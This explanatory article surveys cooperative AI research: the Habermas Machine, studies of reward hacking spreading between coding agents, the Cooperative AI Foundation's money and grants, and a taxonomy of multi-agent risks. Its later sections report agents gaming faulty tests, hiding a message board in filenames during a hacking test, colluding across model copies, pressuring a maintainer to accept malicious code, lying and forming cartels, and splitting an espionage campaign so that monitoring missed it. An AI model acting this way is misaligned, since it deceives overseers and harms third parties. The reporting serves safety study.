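DeepMind also tested AI as a way to help people in the UK cooperate, in experiments with 5,734 participants in total. *Science* published the results in October 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tantum Collins co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 paper on cooperative AI.

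In a typical session, about five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
2. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winners of this simulated election.
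3. The participants rank the statements they receive and write criticisms of the one that comes top.
4. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants vote again.

A round takes about 15 minutes. DeepMind's researchers had fine-tuned both models on data from earlier participants, including their ratings of statements. This was close to the method Shah had suggested, although Shah had been discussing cooperation between AI systems. The fine-tuning seems to have helped, since the system, built on an older model called Chinchilla, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and larger model that had only been given instructions.

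To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and picked one person in each group at random to mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

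A lead of 56 to 44 over amateurs is modest, and the experiment doesn't show how the machine would do against professional mediators. The human mediators also had no chance to revise their statements after criticism, and in the other experiments participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. The machine's practical advantage is speed, since it needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

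### Did the groups become less divided?

Tessler and colleagues measured how divided a group was by asking participants, before and after the session, whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The group's score was the difference between the percentages on each side. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), and a unanimous group scores 100.

This measure rose by about eight points on average in the main experiments, which had 1,692 participants in 349 groups. In the first of three batches, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups became no less divided, so reading other people's views was not enough to explain the change.

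However, the change may have come from a good statement of common ground, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In an exploratory analysis, convergence was similar in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, which could mean that the machine was simply helping majorities win. The researchers estimated how much weight each statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of the group on average and got a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after criticism. The statements therefore did not neglect the minority.

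The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't move.

Participants had little at stake because they didn't have to pay for a policy or keep a promise, so the experiments provide evidence about communication but little about commitment. The machine also can't check facts, so a group of misinformed people could agree on a false statement.

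Critics have questioned the goal of agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas did not think public debate should be steered towards consensus. The same paper summarises Palomo Hernández's objection, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. In response to the general worry about seeking agreement, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

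People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. The survey measures their expectations, since they hadn't seen what such a system produces, but those expectations could determine who takpart. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, points out that the machine could also be unfair to participants. If the second model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write non-standard English, their simulated votes will count for less.

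In *Habermolt* (May 2026), Low, Duys and colleagues let AI agents deliberate for people who weren't there. Each agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and then joins discussions on its own. The platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when the researchers analysed it.

Agents wrote more similar opinions from memory than they did after interviewing the user about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after interviews, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similarity is an indirect measure of whether an agent represents its user. Still, agents with more information about their users did not write more distinctive opinions, so the language model's default position on a topic may have been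 displacing the user's view.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Concordia rewarded agents for fitting in with unfamiliar groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School studied what happens when the group is doing something wrong. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

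Each agent had to write code for a problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as by writing code to produce the faulty test's expected answer, and required agents to report tasks they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

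Even when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases if they read that sentence. Team members with an empty record who didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68. Being in a team had little effect by itself.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label may work as permission, which would explain why agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. Vaid also suggests that a cheat in the record shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats at all.

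The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents still cheated, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Cheating persisted more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record.

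An agent's behaviour when working alone predicted its behaviour in a group well for Claude Opus 5.5 but poorly for gpt-4.1. With gpt-4.1, cheating rose from 9% to 86% when the record contained one accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid reports that Hu and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 far more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats from a teammate's code. Both results can be right because the two studies used different model versions and tasks, but it is unsafe to conclude from them that one company's models are resistant. Vaid's experiments also covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. They show how readily cheating can spread once it starts, but they don't measure how often it starts in ordinary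 use.

The results also complicate the idea of cooperative skill. The Concordia Contest counted following a group's conventions as an ability, but in Vaid's teams a similar readiness to go along with others spread the cheating. One response is to change the rules the agents work under. The Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 post *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* is about how to redesign interactions so that cooperation is rational for agents whatever their goals. Vaid similarly proposes accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and making sure that warnings reach the team before anything is accepted. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop other agents from copying them.

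## The Cooperative AI Foundation: its money, programmes and work on multi-agent risk

The Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for the Melting Pot contest and the Concordia Contest. The foundation began with the short article that Shah reviewed, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, which *Nature* published in May 2021. Dafoe wrote it with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and three of his co-authors on the 2020 paper (Bachrach, Larson and Graepel). They urged scientists to "reconceive artificial intelligence as deeply social". According to the University of Waterloo, where Larson works, they wanted more research on cooperative games, norms and the tools that help people cooperate, and closer ties with fields such as psychology, law and economics.

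The commentary also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose mission was to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. On its website in 2021, the Foundation reported a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that supported research on improving the quality of life of future generations. The Center later became Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures.

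The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* record a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures, presumably part of the original sum. From 2022 to 2024 the Foundation took in about £6.8 million and spent £4.2 million. It ended 2024 with £2.7 million in reserve, about 18 times the minimum it sets itself.

### Who runs the Foundation

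The 2021 website listed five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Ruairi Donnelly and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. All five were still trustees at the end of 2023. Amodei and Donnelly resigned in 2025, Hadfield took over from Dafoe as chair, and Horvitz has since left. Hadfield and Dafoe now serve with Thore Graepel, Jesse Clifton and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

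Dafoe and Graepel work at Google DeepMind, and Clifton is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, so three of the five trustees work for DeepMind or the main funder. But the Foundation is a separate charity with unpaid trustees. It has been registered in England and Wales since December 2022, according to OpenCharities.

A committee that includes outside advisers recommends grants, and the trustees decide on any above £50,000. The threshold was £200,000 in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*, so the trustees now decide on more of the smaller grants. The 2024 accounts report no transactions with related parties. The overlap in personnel makes outside review of the grants more valuable, though it is not evidence that DeepMind or the funder steers the money.

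For several years a managing director and a research director jointly led the staff. In September 2026 the Foundation named Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive, to start in October. Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, as Fernández Ashman (2026) reported in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. The job involves finding a wider range of funders. In its job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, the Foundation conceded that its research priorities, and even its understanding of what cooperative AI means, might have to change because agents were entering society much sooner than expected.

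### Grants and training

The Foundation judges possible projects by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. A project is important if it is likely to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for everyone's benefit, neglected if nobody else is likely to do the work, and tractable if researchers can expect to make progress. If several laboratories are racing to solve the same problem, for example, they will probably solve it without the Foundation's money. The Foundation looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, which is in some tension with the urgency of its job advertisement.

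By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 research grants totalling about $3.1 million. The two largest, of $500,000 each, went to a new game theory laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and to a Stanford project on how people judge whether an agent is helping or hindering others. In July 2025, the foundation published details of five smaller grants and said it had made four more.

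One of the five, worth $213,707, supports Finale Doshi-Velez's work at Harvard on negotiation in humanitarian crises. Aid negotiators often have to build coalitions over many rounds of talks, with information scattered through long case files. The project will train agents to suggest which coalitions to form and use language models to extract the important facts from the files. It will test both tools with ordinary users in invented crises and with teams of frontline negotiators.

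Another grant, worth 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000), supports Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, who is developing ways to measure how good AI systems are at coercion. Some of the same abilities also help AI systems cooperate, so the project is directly relevant to whether the Foundation's policy of differential progress can work.

In 2024 the Foundation received just over 350 grant applications and funded three, for £657,000 in total, with two more under revision. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year if it found enough good proposals, but it spent £1.03 million on grants of all kinds. It had money in reserve, so it seems to have found too few proposals it wanted to fund. The Foundation responded by describing more precisely what it was looking for, asking only the best applicants for a full proposal and adding grants for early-career researchers.

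Its other programmes are meant to produce more such researchers:

- **PhD fellowships.** The first call drew 150 applications, and the Foundation chose 16 fellows, eight of them with full funding. It chose 14 for 2026. Fellows in the 2027 round will get $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing, but no tuition or living stipend, according to *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*.
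- **Summer schools.** These have run every year since 2023. The 2024 school had 46 participants, and the *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* had more than 65.
- **Seminars and courses.** The Foundation runs online seminars and has published a free introductory curriculum.
- **A fellowship in Africa.** The Cooperative AI Foundation announced in June 2026 that the continent's first cooperative AI fellowship had ended.

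### What the figures can show

The Foundation has been fairly open about the limits of its own figures. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) wrote that the Foundation's first impact report necessarily focused on activities and the reasons for thinking they would help, because research grants take years to produce results. The figures show that the Foundation ran events, attracted applicants and paid researchers, but not what those researchers would have done otherwise, which is what matters under the Foundation's own test of neglectedness.

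Of those at the 2024 summer school, 74% said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. But they had applied because they were already interested, and the survey can't show how many will still be in the field in five years. The PhD programme offers a better test of whether the Foundation's support affects careers. The Foundation judged 30% of the 150 applications, or about 45, to be relevant and of high quality, but had only 16 places. It could compare how many of the fellows and how many of the other 29 or so strong applicants go on to work on cooperation. The comparison would be imperfect, since the Foundation presumably picked the people it thought most promising.

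The auditors gave an opinion on the financial statements but not on the trustees' account of the charity's achievements. The trustees reported that 15 entries in the Concordia Contest beat the best baseline agent. In the full analysis, published later, only five did significantly better than its "rational agent" baseline.

The Foundation's clearest claim of influence concerns the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Foundation joined the drafting groups in 2024 and says that later drafts included most of its additions on multi-agent risk. Readers can check this against the drafts, but the drafts don't show whether the additions changed how companies behave.

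### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

The additions came from a draft of the Foundation's main research publication, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025). Lewis Hammond is the Foundation's research director. The starting point is that AI systems which are perfectly safe on their own may still cause harm when they interact. Hammond and colleagues sort such harm by the agents' incentives into three "failure modes":

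- **Miscoordination:** agents that want the same thing fail to achieve it together, like two hunters in the Stag Hunt who both settle for hare.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with a result that is bad for both, like the crash in Chicken.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they shouldn't, like sellers who fix prices.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make another worse. A private channel between agents might prevent miscoordination, but it would also make collusion easier.

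Hammond and colleagues then identify seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The table explains each with an example from elsewhere.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something another doesn't | A proposer can't tell why a responder refuses low offers |
| Network effects | The connections between agents affect how they behave | Cheating was far more common among a cheater's neighbours in Vaid's networks |
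| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours certain kinds of agent | Critch's companies drop human supervision to keep up with rivals |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions to one another get out of hand | Two automated weapons systems each retaliate instantly |
| Commitment problems | Agents can't make promises credible, or can make threats too credible | Both drivers in Chicken lock their steering wheels |
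| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Specialised agents together carry out a plan none could manage alone |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attack | A hacker splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces |

The factors can also combine. In Chicken, for example, an information asymmetry makes the commitment problem more dangerous if one agent can't see whether the other has already committed itself.

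Hammond and colleagues draw on real-world examples and experiments, which can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how often it will happen among large populations of advanced agents run by different companies, because such populations barely existed in February 2025. The taxonomy is therefore best read as a list of possible failures to look for. The part about advanced AI was a forecast, and some of it came true within 18 months.

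### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 the Foundation's research strategist, William Anderson, examined three incidents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, drawing on disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

The first incident happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. They communicated through a hidden message board made of filenames in an internal system for distributing software, and some used attack methods that others had posted there. One agent cited "peers doing it" in its written reasoning as a reason to carry on. OpenAI cleared the board without knowing it was there, and the agents eventually set it up again.

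In the second incident, also during security tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories, and some used GitHub accounts that other copies had created.

In the third case, people directed the agents. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Anthropic's Claude split an espionage campaign into innocent-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was visible only in the campaign as a whole.

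Anderson's first lesson is that a group can lack the safety properties of its members. The espionage campaign supports this well. The Hugging Face attack is harder to interpret because OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring and used models with weaker safeguards against hacking, and outside investigations were still under way in August. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted badly behaved agents as well as making agents behave worse. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid controlled which agents saw a teammate's cheat.

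The second lesson is that failures may be correlated. If something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, makes one copy of a model misbehave, it may affect many copies at once. Anderson therefore wants the monitor to be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family.

Anderson's third lesson, that rogue groups will tend towards ambitious goals, is more speculative. An agent with a very ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face sought only the answers to their test and kept to that goal. Anderson accepts that this is mixed evidence.

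The fourth lesson concerns training. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator, a lead agent that assigns tasks, helped make them defer to one another. Training for independence has its own dangers. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and gave it some business-specific training, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic dropped this training for Claude Opus 4.8. In another Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a codebase had orders to convert it to different programming languages. They often tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware.

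These cases cover the three failure modes unevenly. The OpenAI and Mythos incidents involved collusion, the evidence for conflict comes from experiments, and none is a clear case of miscoordination. In each of the three incidents, the agents that worked together came from a single developer, so the incidents provide little evidence of how agents from different companies, acting for people with different interests, interact in ordinary business.

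### Proposals for governance

In September 2026 the Foundation published a memo on what governments and companies should do about such risks. It grew out of a workshop in Paris that the Foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and that brought together 40 experts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists five areas for action:

1. **Identify** agents through standard IDs and registries, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible.
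2. **Evaluate** how agents behave when they interact, including whether they collude or fight.
3. **Monitor** agents continuously, with automatic ways to contain trouble at the speed at which AI operates.
4. **Report** incidents before they grow into wider failures.
5. **Incentivise** good behaviour through liability rules, insurance and the standards that buyers set.

The incidents help explain the first three proposals. An account name is little use for tracing an agent that has borrowed another agent's account, as copies of Mythos 5 did. Testing each Claude agent separately would not have exposed the espionage campaign, and OpenAI failed to notice the message board even when it deleted it. But someone still has to find out whether the proposals work. An ID system, for instance, helps only if agents can't easily obtain false IDs.

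### The $10 million call

On 11 June 2026 the Foundation and four partners invited researchers to apply for a share of up to $10 million. The partners were Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the American philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* sets out four research areas:

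- **Sandboxes and testbeds**, such as simulated marketplaces in which researchers can watch agents interact safely.
- **The science of agent networks**, including how a group acquires abilities its members lack and when it becomes unstable.
- **Agent infrastructure**, meaning the systems for identity, reputation and commitment on which dealings between agents depend.
- **Oversight and control** of agents already in use.

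Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or between $300,000 and $1 million for larger projects, over one or two years. The fund would pay for only ten projects at $1 million each. Companies could join a project but not lead one, and applicants had to explain why commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem. Schmidt Sciences manages the process.

*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full text of the Cooperative AI Foundation's call, credits three works as its inspiration: Hammond and colleagues' report, ARIA's argument that agents need secure ways to make contracts without an intermediary, and Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). *Distributional AGI Safety* starts from the observation that most safety research assumes a single powerful system.

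The DeepMind paper's hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills. Corporations can do things that none of their employees can do alone, and markets use prices to combine information that no single trader has. Groups of AI agents might become generally intelligent in a similar way. Cost is another reason to expect this, since a specialised agent may be cheaper for many tasks than one system that can do everything.

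If the hypothesis is right, a developer could test every agent thoroughly and still miss the point at which the group became dangerous. The argument for it relies on analogy and economics, and companies might prefer one general model if coordinating many specialised agents proves expensive. The call doesn't depend on the hypothesis, however, because price-fixing agents could do harm without amounting to AGI.

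In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind wrote that no laboratory could solve the problem of multi-agent safety alone and that independent researchers were essential. Google DeepMind also develops the kind of agents whose risks the fund will study, so the independence of the research will depend partly on how the partners choose projects and what conditions they attach to the funding. The call allows each funder to add its own conditions.

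The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website shows that the call, which had an August deadline, is closed, but it lists no recipients.

### From joint gains to risk

In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues defined the field by what people and machines could gain together, and discussed collusion and coercion as possible downsides. Hammond and colleagues start from three kinds of failure, one of which is collusion, or cooperation between parties that should not be cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation had already signalled this change in its 2024 strategy, which said it wanted to understand and "control" cooperation between AI systems. It avoided the word "encourage" because such cooperation is sometimes undesirable.

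The emphasis has shifted towards safety. The 2020 paper already discussed risk at length, and the Foundation still supports work on joint gains, such as the Harvard negotiation project and an August 2026 workshop on AI for democracy. But all four areas of the $10 million call are about making interactions between agents safe, and none is about using AI to help people reach agreement, as the Habermas Machine did.

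The test of neglectedness may explain part of this. Companies can make money from agents that find good deals for their customers, so they have a reason to develop these without a charity's help. They have less reason to study harm that falls on outsiders or arises from the combined effect of everyone's agents. But neglectedness is also a reason to fund some work on joint gains. Pandemic preparedness, the larger example in the 2020 paper, would benefit almost everyone, yet no company stands to earn much by helping states keep their promises to one another.
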